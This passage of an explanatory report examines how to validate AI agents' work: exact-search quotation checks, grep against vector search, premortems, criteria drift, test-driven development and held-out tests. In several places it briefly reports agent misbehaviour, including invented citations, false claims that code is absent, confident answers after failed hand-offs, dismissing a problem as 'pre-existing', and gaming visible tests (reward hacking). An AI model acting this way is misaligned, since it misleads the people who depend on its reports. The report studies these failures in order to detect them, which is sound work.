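Step 4 prevents a serious false acceptance. If the script fails to extract the quotation from the memo and searches for an empty pattern, grep matches every line and returns 0, so the check passes. A very short quotation is almost as bad, because a phrase like "the Supplier shall" may appear in a contract dozens of times. Step 5 uses the fixed-string option because some punctuation has a special meaning in a regular expression. For example, three dots match any three characters.

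Every such change also makes the check more tolerant. When a line ends with "long-" and the next begins with "term", step 1 produces "longterm", which does not match "long-term" in the memo. The script could delete all hyphens from both texts, but then "re-sign the lease" would match "resign the lease". Deleting all punctuation would turn both "1,500" and "15.00" into "1500". A safer script tries the quotation against two versions of the source, one with line-end hyphens removed and one with them kept, and leaves other punctuation alone.

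Quotations that omit words need more care. If the memo quotes "The Supplier shall ... pay the penalty", the script can search for the words on either side of the dots and confirm that they appear in the right order. This check would also pass if the source said "The Supplier shall not in any circumstances pay the penalty". The script can detect the gap and print the missing words, but a person has to decide whether the omission is fair.

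### When an accurate quotation fails

A missing match does not prove that the agent invented the words, though invented citations have appeared in court filings. A page header or footnote number may interrupt the sentence in the extracted text, or scanning software may have read "rn" as "m". The agent may also have quoted another edition, or followed the convention of writing "[t]he" where the source has "The".

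A text search can also fail because of how the text is stored. According to the ripgrep guide, a file and a pattern must use the same encoding, the scheme that represents characters as bytes, unless the program converts one of them. Even a search that ignores case can miss a match. The German "ß" does not match "SS", its normal capital form, according to GNU's manual.

A failed search should therefore lead to a second look. The script could find the most similar passage in the source and show both versions to a person, who can usually tell a scanning error from a changed word. It could also report the failure to the agent and instruct it to copy the quotation from the source again or remove it. The agent might then substitute a sentence that passes the search but doesn't support the memo's point.

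### Words present, claim unsupported

Suppose the memo continues: "The Customer can therefore claim damages for late delivery." The quotation passes the check because its words are in the contract, but clause 12.3 deals only with notice of a delay and gives no right to damages. The search does not test whether the quoted words support the memo's conclusion.

A quotation can mislead in other ways even when its words are accurate and grep correctly returns 0, meaning it found a match. The next sentence may contain an exception. In a court judgment, the quoted passage may be the losing side's argument, which the judge summarised before rejecting it. The file may be an early draft that the parties never signed.

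A script can make the reviewer's job easier by printing the text around each match. GNU grep can print the lines before and after a match, but steps 1 and 2 have turned the whole contract into a single line, so grep would print all of it. The script should instead print only a few hundred characters on either side of the match. It can also search the source page by page, to show the reviewer which page to open. It would then miss quotations that run across two pages, unless it also searches each pair of neighbouring pages together.

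Exact text search saves the reviewer from having to find each quotation, which can take longer than reading it. The reviewer still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim.

### Finding material with grep or vector search

The main alternative to grep for finding material is vector search, also called semantic search. A model converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that text with similar meanings gets similar numbers, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are nearest to the question's. A question about "late delivery" can find a clause about "delay", which grep would miss. But vector search normally returns the nearest passages even if none is relevant, so it is poorly suited to showing that something is absent. It may also treat "within ten days" and "within thirty days" as similar, which helps an agent find deadlines but makes vector search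 dangerous for checking quotations.

Three studies from 2026 compared the two methods for finding material. They measured whether the agent gave the right answer or found the right files, but not how often an exact search correctly accepts or rejects finished work.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy PwC, reports the most favourable results for grep. The researchers asked agents 116 questions about long chat histories, such as what a user had said about a preference or how long ago something had happened. Each question came with 39 to 66 conversations, most of them irrelevant. The researchers tested five models in ten pairings with four harnesses: their own Chronos and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Another model graded the answers.

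They also varied how the search results reached the model. In one arrangement, the harness placed them directly in the model's prompt. In the other, it saved them to a file, which the agent then had to open or search. Four of the ten pairings show the range of the results:

| Harness and model | grep, in prompt | Vector, in prompt | grep, in file | Vector, in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
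| Chronos, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 83.6% | 80.2% | 81.9% |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.2% | 62.9% | 85.3% | 72.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 93.1% | 75.9% | 55.2% | 67.2% |

With results in the prompt, grep did better than vector search in all ten pairings. Its narrowest lead was two questions out of 116 (76.7% against 75.0%), and its widest was 27. With results in files, vector search did better in five of the ten. Codex with GPT-5.4 answered 44 fewer questions correctly with grep when it had to open a file, although the search tool and the conversations were the same. Sen and colleagues suggest that some harnesses handle the extra step unreliably. The harness also mattered with grep results in the prompt, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code.

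The Chronos harness began every run by giving the model the 15 best vector results, even when the agent could only use grep afterwards, so its results do not test grep alone. The paper describes no such step for the other three harnesses, where grep also led in all five pairings with results in the prompt.

A second experiment in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the first. The researchers varied the number of irrelevant conversations, and vector search led in five of nine pairings when all of them were included. In that condition, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep, compared with 76.7% in the first experiment. The paper does not explain the difference, so the exact margins in either experiment are hard to rely on.

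Sen and colleagues think grep did well because many answers depended on details, such as a date or a number, that appeared word for word in the conversations. They did not test this by examining the agents' individual searches. They also limit their claim to this kind of task and expect that results could differ where sources rarely use the same words as the question, as in a synthesis of scientific papers.

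### Finding code

Programming tasks gave different results. In October, *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested models with fewer than two billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Each agent received a description of a software fault and had to name the files the human programmer had changed to fix it. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and falls if an agent misses correct files or names wrong ones.

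On a set of 300 faults in seven programming languages, an untrained model scored 17.01 points higher with semantic search than with grep. After two stages of training on the task, the lead shrank to 3.84 points (54.00 against 50.16). Semantic search was also faster. On a computer without a graphics processor, the average search took 20 seconds, compared with 36 for grep, not counting the time to build the index, the searchable store of numbers that semantic search needs.

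The trained agent with grep did better on more precise targets. On a separate set of 300 Python faults, it scored 25.05 for naming the right functions, compared with 9.53 for the agent with semantic search. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that exact matching helps an agent tell specific names apart once it has reached the right file. This is consistent with using exact search for the rename check, which depends only on the exact name.

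Several of the researchers work for LightOn, and they tested their own semantic search tool. The agents with that tool could also use ordinary text search, so the experiment compared text search alone with both methods together. It did not include large models, which may be better at guessing the words to search for.

In August 2026, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues reported a larger advantage for semantic search in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*. They gave four models 720 questions about 15 Python projects, such as where a program used a particular setting. Agents with semantic search answered 65.2% correctly, compared with 46.2% for agents with grep-style search. The lead ranged from 5.6 percentage points for one model to 49.6 for another. A model judge graded the answers, and its verdicts matched the majority verdict of a human panel on 84% of a sample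 of 800.

The two designs differed in how they divided the work as well as how they searched, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. With semantic search, a single agent did everything. With grep-style search, a planning agent could delegate the searching to a second agent, which returned a summary. In 41.8% of the failures under this design, the hand-off between the two agents went wrong, and the planner usually gave a confident answer anyway. The results don't show how a single agent using grep would have performed.

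In 14.9% of the failures with semantic search and 8.5% of those with grep-style search, the agent falsely claimed that the code in question did not exist. An agent's statement that it found no remaining uses of `add_tax` therefore needs the same caution as exit code 1, and the harness should run the search itself.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also identify an advantage of grep that their scores could not capture, because they tested fixed copies of the projects. Grep reads the current files, whereas semantic search relies on an index built in advance, which becomes outdated as the files change. A check on an agent's work runs just after the agent has changed something, when an outdated index is most likely to give wrong results.

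### Measuring exact search as a validator

To measure how well exact search catches errors, researchers would need finished work with known defects. For quotations, they could collect memos containing accurate, altered and invented quotations, run the search, and count how many bad quotations it accepts and how many accurate ones it flags. Repeating the count after each change to how the search handles spaces, hyphens and quotation marks would show which changes help and which let altered wording through.

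In the receipts experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, the results for one collection imply that at least half of the answers that passed the text filter were defective, though these answers came from small models. The filter confirmed that the values were on the receipt, but it could not detect missing values or values in the wrong field.

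## The argument for anticipating failures, and its limits

Every check described so far looks for a failure that somebody had thought of. Accountants know that people swap digits in totals, so someone wrote an arithmetic rule to catch the error. Many practitioners conclude that anyone who delegates a job to an agent should first write down how it could go wrong. Others think people are bad at predicting these failures and should instead run the agent and read what it produces.

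### The case for deciding in advance

A person who opens a fluent memo without first deciding what it must contain will probably judge it by what is there. A lawyer who wrote "must cover the cap on damages" beforehand will notice if the cap is missing. *Why evals should come before everything else in LLM development, not after*, a personal blog post, similarly argues that people who write evals (tests of an AI system's output) late unconsciously fit them to what the system already does well. The post offers no data, but there is some evidence that models do something similar. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) examined models that write a program before its tests and found that the code strongly influenced the tests, which tended to repeat the code's assumptions and overlook its defects.

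The second step is that a specific failure can have its own check, as when the arithmetic rule checks for swapped digits. A warning about the same failure can also go into the agent's instructions, as what Böckeler calls a guide.

Errors caught early also take less work to correct. If an agent applies the wrong tax rate and a check stops it at the first invoice, only one entry needs correcting. If the error is found at the end of the quarter, there may be five hundred entries to correct, along with a tax return. In *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), Osmani argues for feedback throughout the work instead of a single review at the end, partly because agents produce more code than people can read. He gives no measurements of how much work this saves.

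Finally, an agent can correct its own work against a stated criterion, as in the correction loop for invoices. This helps only if the criterion is right, because an agent will also work hard to satisfy a wrong one.

All four steps depend on people being able to name the important failures before they see any work. Engineers and project managers have methods for this that are much older than AI agents.

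### Failure mode analysis and the premortem

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis since the US military issued a procedure for it in 1949. They go through a design part by part, list how each part could fail, and note what would happen if it did. In a common version, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to decide what to deal with first. For the invoice agent, with illustrative ratings, the list might begin like this:

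| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent swaps two digits in the total | Firm pays the wrong amount | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Agent enters the same invoice twice | Firm pays twice | 7 | 2 | 4 | 56 |
| Agent records the haulier as the supplier | Firm pays the wrong company | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |

The swapped digits score low because the arithmetic check already catches them. If the firm adds a lookup of the seller's VAT number, the difficulty of detecting a wrong supplier might fall from 7 to 2, and the product from 168 to 48. The ratings are guesses, and multiplying them can hide how severe a failure would be. A failure that would ruin the firm but is rare and fairly easy to spot (10 × 1 × 2) also scores 20.

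The premortem is quicker and needs no ratings. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, proposed it for teams about to start a project. The leader explains the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, and the team collects them in turn. Klein argues that people speak more freely when asked what did go wrong than what might. In one of his examples, a team was building software for planning air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that it would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field.

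A lawyer could do this alone before asking an agent for the memo on the supply contract. The lawyer imagines that it is next month and the client has lost money by relying on the memo. Perhaps the agent quoted an unsigned draft, or missed a later clause that limits damages. To guard against these mistakes, the lawyer can give the agent only the signed version and require the memo to list every clause that mentions damages.

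The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. *The premortem*, a chapter that reviews the evidence, reports instead that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the longer lists may or may not have been more accurate. The result also does not show whether any project turned out better.

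The same chapter describes two later experiments. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That reduction is useful if the students were overconfident, but the experiment did not show whether they had found the plan's real faults.

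Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing this. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. An expert panel judged that teams using a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams also found more of the surprises from the real project. This is the best evidence for the method, but it comes from one scenario and about twenty teams.

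None of these experiments involved AI agents. A premortem also draws on what participants already know. The engineer who worried about the laptops was familiar with them, but someone delegating to an agent for the first time may not know how agents fail.

### How much defective work gets through

A short calculation shows what a check achieves and what it leaves behind. Let *p* be the share of the agent's work that is defective before any check, *d* the share of defective work that the check rejects, and *f* the share of sound work that it wrongly rejects. Then:

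Defective share of accepted work = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the defective work that passes, and the bottom is everything that passes. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 invoice entries and 20% are defective (p = 0.2). The check catches 80% of the defective entries (d = 0.8) and rejects 5% of the sound ones (f = 0.05). Then 40 of the 200 defective entries pass, along with 760 of the 800 sound ones. The firm therefore accepts 800 entries, of which 40, or 5%, are defective.

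The firm now adds a second check, which raises no false alarms and would catch half of all defective entries if it ran alone. Its value depends on which half:

| Checks | Defective entries accepted | Sound entries accepted | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| First check only | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Second check misses entries independently of the first | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
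| Second check catches a quarter of what the first missed | 30 | 760 | 3.8% |
| Second check has the same blind spots as the first | 40 | 760 | 5% |

In the last row, the second check rejects 100 defective entries, but the first had already rejected all of them, so the firm pays for a second check that adds no protection. Someone who tested the second check only on its own would not notice this.

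The result also depends on how many of the agent's entries are defective to begin with. If 5% are, then 1.1% of the entries accepted after the first check alone are defective. If half are, the figure is 17.4%.

The figure of 80% can also describe how well a firm has anticipated failures. Suppose its list covers the causes of 80% of defective entries, and it has a perfect check for each cause. Then all 40 defective entries it accepts have failed in ways that nobody listed, so improving the existing checks cannot catch any of them. The firm also can't calculate *d* from the rejected entries, since it doesn't know what its checks missed. It has to compare a sample of accepted entries with the invoices.

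### Checks with the same blind spots

Two checks that come from the same source often miss the same errors. If one model misreads the specification and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests will contain the same mistake and won't catch it. *On the risk of coding before testing* calls this a loss of independence between the code and its verification. Writing the tests first stops the model from copying assumptions from the code, but it can still misread the specification the same way twice.

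Agreement between several answers has the same weakness. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 research and supporting records, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) discuss a method that gives a test more weight when several candidate programs agree on its answer. These programs may all share one misconception. Liang and colleagues recommend recording separately who chose a test's input, who decided the expected output, and what confirmed that output. If a firm records these for its invoice tests and finds the same model in all three roles, the tests offer less protection than their number suggests.

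A second check is more likely to catch what the first one missed if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a lookup in the tax register to catch a wrong supplier.

### People revise their criteria as they read

The case against relying on anticipation starts with how people grade real output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool built to help people write automatic checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each. The user then marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

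Nine practitioners tried it on a task that extracted names from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two at first failed any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns. Others could not decide whether "#Nike" should count as a mention of Nike until they came across it. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

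Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before grading some outputs. But the proper-noun example could support either side of the argument. The two participants may have learned that a few stray words did no harm, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it, which fixed criteria are meant to prevent. The study had no independent measure of the right standard, so it can't show which happened.

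The EvalGen study also gives some support for anticipating failures. EvalGen's model suggested criteria based on the prompt for the task, and eight of the nine participants said these matched what they wanted. In this small group, people could foresee much of what mattered, then refined it by reading outputs.

In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) generally advise against writing evals before building a feature, because a language model can fail in too many ways for anyone to anticipate. They recommend starting with error analysis, which means reading real outputs, recording what went wrong, and writing checks for the errors that turn up. They make an exception for constraints known from the start, such as a rule that a chatbot must never mention competitors. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, on Husain's website, calls skipping error analysis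 the most common mistake teams make. This advice rests on consulting experience, and it is not independent of the study, because Shankar co-wrote both.

*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by Mullen and Gunderman of Google (2026), gives similar advice to people who build coding agents. It recommends using the agent for real work first, without a suite of evals, and later picking a recent mistake, such as forgetting to run the tests, and writing a check for it. Nicholas Carlini, who had a team of agents write a C compiler, also added tests as failures appeared.

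This advice suits products and agents that do the same kind of work many times. A team whose product answers thousands of customers can read a hundred answers before it settles its criteria. A lawyer who needs one memo has no earlier memos from the same agent to read, and the first failure could reach her client. The only list of possible failures available to her may be one made in advance.

When the work repeats, people can revise their criteria without tailoring them to the output they are grading. They can finish grading a batch under the old criteria, write down the change and the reason for it, and apply the new version to the next batch. Regrading a few old outputs would show whether the new criteria accept work they had rightly rejected.

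### Do tests have to come first?

Programmers have argued about a narrower version of this question for decades. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small test that fails, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code, and repeats. Supporters attribute the method's benefits to writing the test first, because the test then specifies what the code should do before the code exists.

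Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to find out which part of test-driven development helps. They collected 82 observations of 39 professional programmers from two companies during training workshops. For each observation, they measured how long and how steady the work cycles were, how often the programmer wrote the test first, and how much time the programmer spent tidying the code. They judged quality by running their own acceptance tests on the finished programs.

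Whether programmers wrote tests before or after code made no important difference, and the statistical models that best explained quality and productivity did not include it. Programmers who worked in short, steady cycles tended to get better results. Shortening cycles from about 50 minutes, the longest, to the average of about eight was associated with a gain of up to 14 points on the 100-point quality scale. But the programmers chose their own cycles, so better programmers may simply work in shorter steps. Even the best model explained only about 12% of the variation in quality.

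The result is weaker evidence against anticipating failures than it first appears. The study compared writing tests early with writing them late, but every programmer started with the same fixed list of small requirements, so somebody had already decided what the software should do. Fucci and colleagues note that writing tests first may help people discover missing or mistaken requirements, and that their design could not have detected this benefit.

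Experiments with agents show that telling them to test first is not enough by itself. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave a small open model 100 real software faults to fix and compared its normal prompt with one that told it to write tests first. A third version added a file listing which existing tests could break after changes to each part of the program.

| | Normal prompt | Told to write tests first | Tests first, plus the list of tests at risk |
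|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Previously passing tests that the agent broke | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one such test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to check more than they need a procedure. A list of those tests is a form of anticipation, since it names what a particular change could damage. However, much of the result depends on four patches, which caused 683 of the 799 broken tests under the tests-first prompt. With the list, the agent produced no patch for those four faults. About a third of the patches still broke something. The researchers also used a compressed model that runs on an ordinary computer, and larger models may follow the procedure better.

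*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports a more favourable result for test-driven work. Across 20 web applications, both coding agents scored higher on average with each test-driven arrangement than without it. But in some cases the model that judged the tests gave wrong verdicts. The agent then repaired things that worked and used up its attempts before it reached the real defects.

Where tests do help, the improvement may come from the information they contain rather than from providing them before the code is written. Liang and colleagues point out that providing tests first also gives the model more information about what the user wants. A fuller written specification might produce the same improvement.

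### Which failures people can foresee

People can most easily foresee failures that break an existing rule, such as a tax rate, a court's page limit or a ban on emailing the client. They can also list the mistakes human workers make in the same job, since an agent can record the wrong supplier for the same reasons a clerk does.

Failures that depend on how an agent behaves are harder to foresee. Few people would have predicted that Richardson's coding agent would avoid fixing a problem by calling it "pre-existing". Other failures come from wishes the user never stated, which the user often discovers by reading an output.

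Even when people foresee a failure, they may not know how often it will happen. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, used 21 criteria that a model had proposed after 720 trial runs on 90 tasks. The agent failed the criterion on protecting secret values in 81.8% of the runs, but the criterion on using only allowed tools in 2.8%. A careful person could have written both criteria in advance, but without the runs would have had no good reason to spend more effort on the first.

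### The cost of too many criteria

Checking for everything that could go wrong can reject a lot of sound work, because false alarms add up. If ten checks each reject 5% of sound work, independently of one another, together they reject about 40% of it. If those ten catch no more defective work than the single check in the earlier example, the defective share of accepted entries rises from 5% to 7.7%, because fewer sound entries get through.

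Criteria that prescribe a method are especially likely to reject good work. Mullen and Gunderman warn that an agent may take an unexpected but correct path on a complex task, and that a check requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls will reject that path. They recommend strict checks for simple tasks and checks on the outcome for complex ones. For the legal memo, "covers every clause on damages" is a safer criterion than "opens the contract before the correspondence".

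Husain and Shankar also point out that it takes effort to build checks for failures that never happen. They suggest asking whether each failure justifies that effort. For a rare but ruinous failure, such as an agent paying a fraudster, the answer can be yes even if nobody has seen it happen.

### Foreseen and discovered criteria compared

An experiment to settle the dispute would give one group time to write criteria before seeing any output, and another group the same amount of time to read outputs and then write criteria. It would then test both lists on new work with known defects. No published study appears to have done this for agents. The closest one compares criteria that stay fixed with criteria that change.

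In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a system that improves an agent's harness in rounds. In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the model looks for recurring mistakes and turns them into criteria. It then changes the harness to address the ten criteria that best separate failed runs from successful ones. The researchers tested the finished harness on tasks the system had never used, in five fields including programming, mathematics and office work.

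| Criteria that guided the changes | Average score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Updated every round, top ten used | 53.7 |
| Updated every round, all used | 49.0 |
| No written criteria | 45.8 |
| Fixed at the start | 44.4 |

The agent scored 44.2 with its original harness, so criteria fixed at the start brought almost no improvement on new tasks and did slightly worse than no criteria. Chen and colleagues explain that once the system has dealt with the first mistakes, old criteria keep attention on them while new mistakes go unnoticed. The second row is further evidence that a longer list can do harm. In the full list, 29.9% of the criteria did little or nothing to distinguish failures from successes.

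These averages come from one mid-sized model, and the gap between updated and fixed criteria ranged from 18 points in office work to 1.6 in information retrieval. The experiment also provides little evidence about human foresight, because nobody tried to predict the failures. The system draws its criteria from watching the agent work, so the experiment compared old observations with new ones. *DRACO* has the same limitation, since even its "static" criteria came from trial runs.

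Chen and colleagues' system used its criteria only to suggest changes to the harness, so they did not determine whether work was acceptable either. The system kept a change only if it raised the score on a separate set of tasks, and the standard for success on those tasks did not change.

In office work, the first criterion required the agent to run every script it wrote and look for errors. By the fourth round, another criterion required it to confirm that the finished file existed under the right name. An experienced manager might have listed both before the first run, although this is easier to say in hindsight.

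## Experiments on test suites

Researchers can find out whether tests improve a coding agent's work by giving it more, fewer or different tests and counting the tasks it completes.

Two of the main experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a description of a real problem and the project's code from before a programmer fixed it. The agent changes the code without seeing the tests used to grade the change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass if the fix works, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The agent solves the task only if all the tests pass.

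### Agents that write their own tests

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on these tasks. In the first 3,000, six models each attempted all 500 tasks in the same simple harness, and most of these runs came from public records. The prompt recommended testing edge cases (unusual inputs, such as an empty file) but let the agent decide whether and how to do so.

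| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 12 tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking in 488, yet GPT-5.2 solved 42 more tasks. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show what the test files contributed. Comparing the tasks each model solved with those it failed is a little more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it failed. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the two figures were almost the same (97.5% and 97.8%).

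The test files also printed values more often than they checked them. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and reports a failure if it is false. In the solved tasks where it wrote test files, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 5 assertions and 20 lines that only printed a value. The other four models that wrote enough files to compare also printed more than they asserted. A printed value can help an agent understand the program, but the agent still has to decide whether the value is right. Over half of the assertions required one exact answer, which the agent had to supply.

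GPT-5.2's figure of 2.4% is based only on new files whose names marked them as tests. An agent could also run the project's own tests or type a short check directly into the command line, and neither would be counted, so the figure does not show that GPT-5.2 left nearly all its work untested.

### Prompts for and against new tests

For the other 2,000 runs, Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the prompt. They asked two models to write at least one new test file for each task and told two others not to write any. They then compared each model's results with its original ones.

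| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and users often pay by the token. Three of the four models used significantly more or fewer tokens under the new prompt. None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant.

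The agents told not to write tests could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment compared existing tests alone with existing tests plus new ones. It therefore does not show that tests are useless. Some agents also ignored the instruction. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, still wrote test files in about 30% of the tasks.

Each model attempted each task once under each prompt, so chance could have a large effect on the results. GPT-5.2's total stayed at 359, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of these changes may be normal variation between runs. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from 32 fewer solved tasks to 6 more, and a team would notice a loss of 32 tasks in 500. The researchers say that their results do not establish that the two prompts are equally effective.

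If Kimi's loss of 13 tasks is real, the agent saved about 12.6 million input tokens for each task it lost. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a failed task. The benchmark also doesn't measure some benefits of tests. A good test file can stay in the project and catch a later mistake, or show a reviewer what the agent checked.

### Existing tests chosen for the task

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to make better use of tests that programmers had already written. Their paper, *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, presents TestPrune, a tool that picks out the few regression tests most relevant to a problem.

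TestPrune first uses a model to identify the functions that are probably at fault and the ten test files that look most relevant. It runs those tests and records which lines of the suspect functions each one reaches. It selects the test that reaches the most lines, then keeps adding the test that reaches the most remaining lines until no test reaches a new one. If several tests tie, it keeps more than one. The full test suites contained roughly 9,000 to 12,000 tests on average and took almost 24 minutes to run. TestPrune reduced them to about 9 tests, which took 52 seconds.

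The researchers told two agents to run the selected tests before starting work and again after writing a fix. One agent attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the other attempted the 300 similar tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Solved originally | Solved with selected tests | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trae Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 500 | 325 | 351 | 43 | 17 |
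| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 300 | 170 | 186 | 24 | 8 |

Both improvements were statistically significant, and the average cost per task fell by 8% for Trae Agent and 23% for SWE-agent. In one task, the agent's first fix broke the program's handling of an empty folder. A selected test failed, and the agent used the message to correct the fix. In another task, the names and code of the selected tests helped the agent find the faulty function before it had changed anything. The original agent had changed a different function and never solved the problem.

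Chen, Ahmed and colleagues found that the main cause of the 25 newly failed tasks was tests that covered the general area but missed the specific fault. When these tests all passed, the agent took this as proof that its fix worked and stopped. Without them, it would have kept looking and might have found the right answer. An instruction to run selected tests should therefore also require the agent to confirm that the reported problem is gone.

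### Whether authorship explains the difference

One experiment found no clear benefit from tests that agents wrote, and the other found a benefit from tests that people wrote. A plausible reason is that programmers usually know how their project should behave, and their tests record decisions that the task description may not mention, while an agent's own tests can overlook the same cases as its fix.

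But the two experiments differ in other ways. The agents in both could already run the project's tests under the original prompt. TestPrune added guidance on which tests to run and when, much like the list of tests at risk in the *TDAD* experiment. The models also differed, and the weaker ones in the TestPrune experiment may have needed more guidance.

Another result in the TestPrune study suggests that who wrote the tests is not the whole explanation. The study also applied the tool to Agentless, a system that generates 40 possible fixes for each problem and uses tests to choose one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Agentless originally solved 254 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Replacing its regression tests with TestPrune's selection raised the total to 260, and adding more tests that a model had written to reproduce the reported fault raised it to 278. The model's tests therefore accounted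 for most of the improvement, although the model had seen relevant human tests while writing some of them.

How Agentless used the tests may matter as much as who wrote them. Even an imperfect test can help rank 40 different fixes, because wrong fixes are likely to fail it more often than right ones. An agent with only one fix instead uses the test to decide whether to stop. Neither study made a fair comparison of authorship, which would give the same agent the same tasks and about the same number of tests, written by people in one condition and by a model in the other, and run each condition several times.

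### Visible and held-out tests

An agent can correct its work only against tests it can see. Those tests become less reliable evidence of quality once the agent has adjusted its work to pass them. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, avoid this problem.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used held-out tests to measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of finished software. Agents had to build 30 programs from written specifications. In the researchers' own versions, the smallest program, which reads data files, took about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, the core of an operating system, took about 110,000. The visible tests mostly checked one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combined features that the specification required to work together.

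The invoice program's tests could be split in a similar way. One visible test might check a credit note, and another might check an invoice with two tax rates. The held-out test would check a credit note with two tax rates. A program that handles each feature separately could pass both visible tests and fail the held-out one.

The researchers compared the two results:

Gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

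A program that passes 98% of visible tests and 60% of held-out tests has a gap of 38 percentage points. Across roughly 2,000 runs, the agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, so those results hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones. The held-out results varied widely. For Claude Code, the average gap was about 43 to 48 points.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues described the bad cases using the 90th percentile, the gap that one run in ten exceeds. It grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the researchers' own version. (The abstract gives 28 and does not mention that the figure refers to the 90th percentile.) Size was a weak predictor for any particular program, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among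 those over 25,000.

More capable models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. Giving the agents more time to improve their work didn't reliably close the gaps, which sometimes grew.

### Gaming or unfinished work

Gaming a test, which researchers often call reward hacking, means passing it without doing the work it is supposed to check. Zhao and colleagues treat every positive gap as reward hacking, but their own examples suggest this is too broad.

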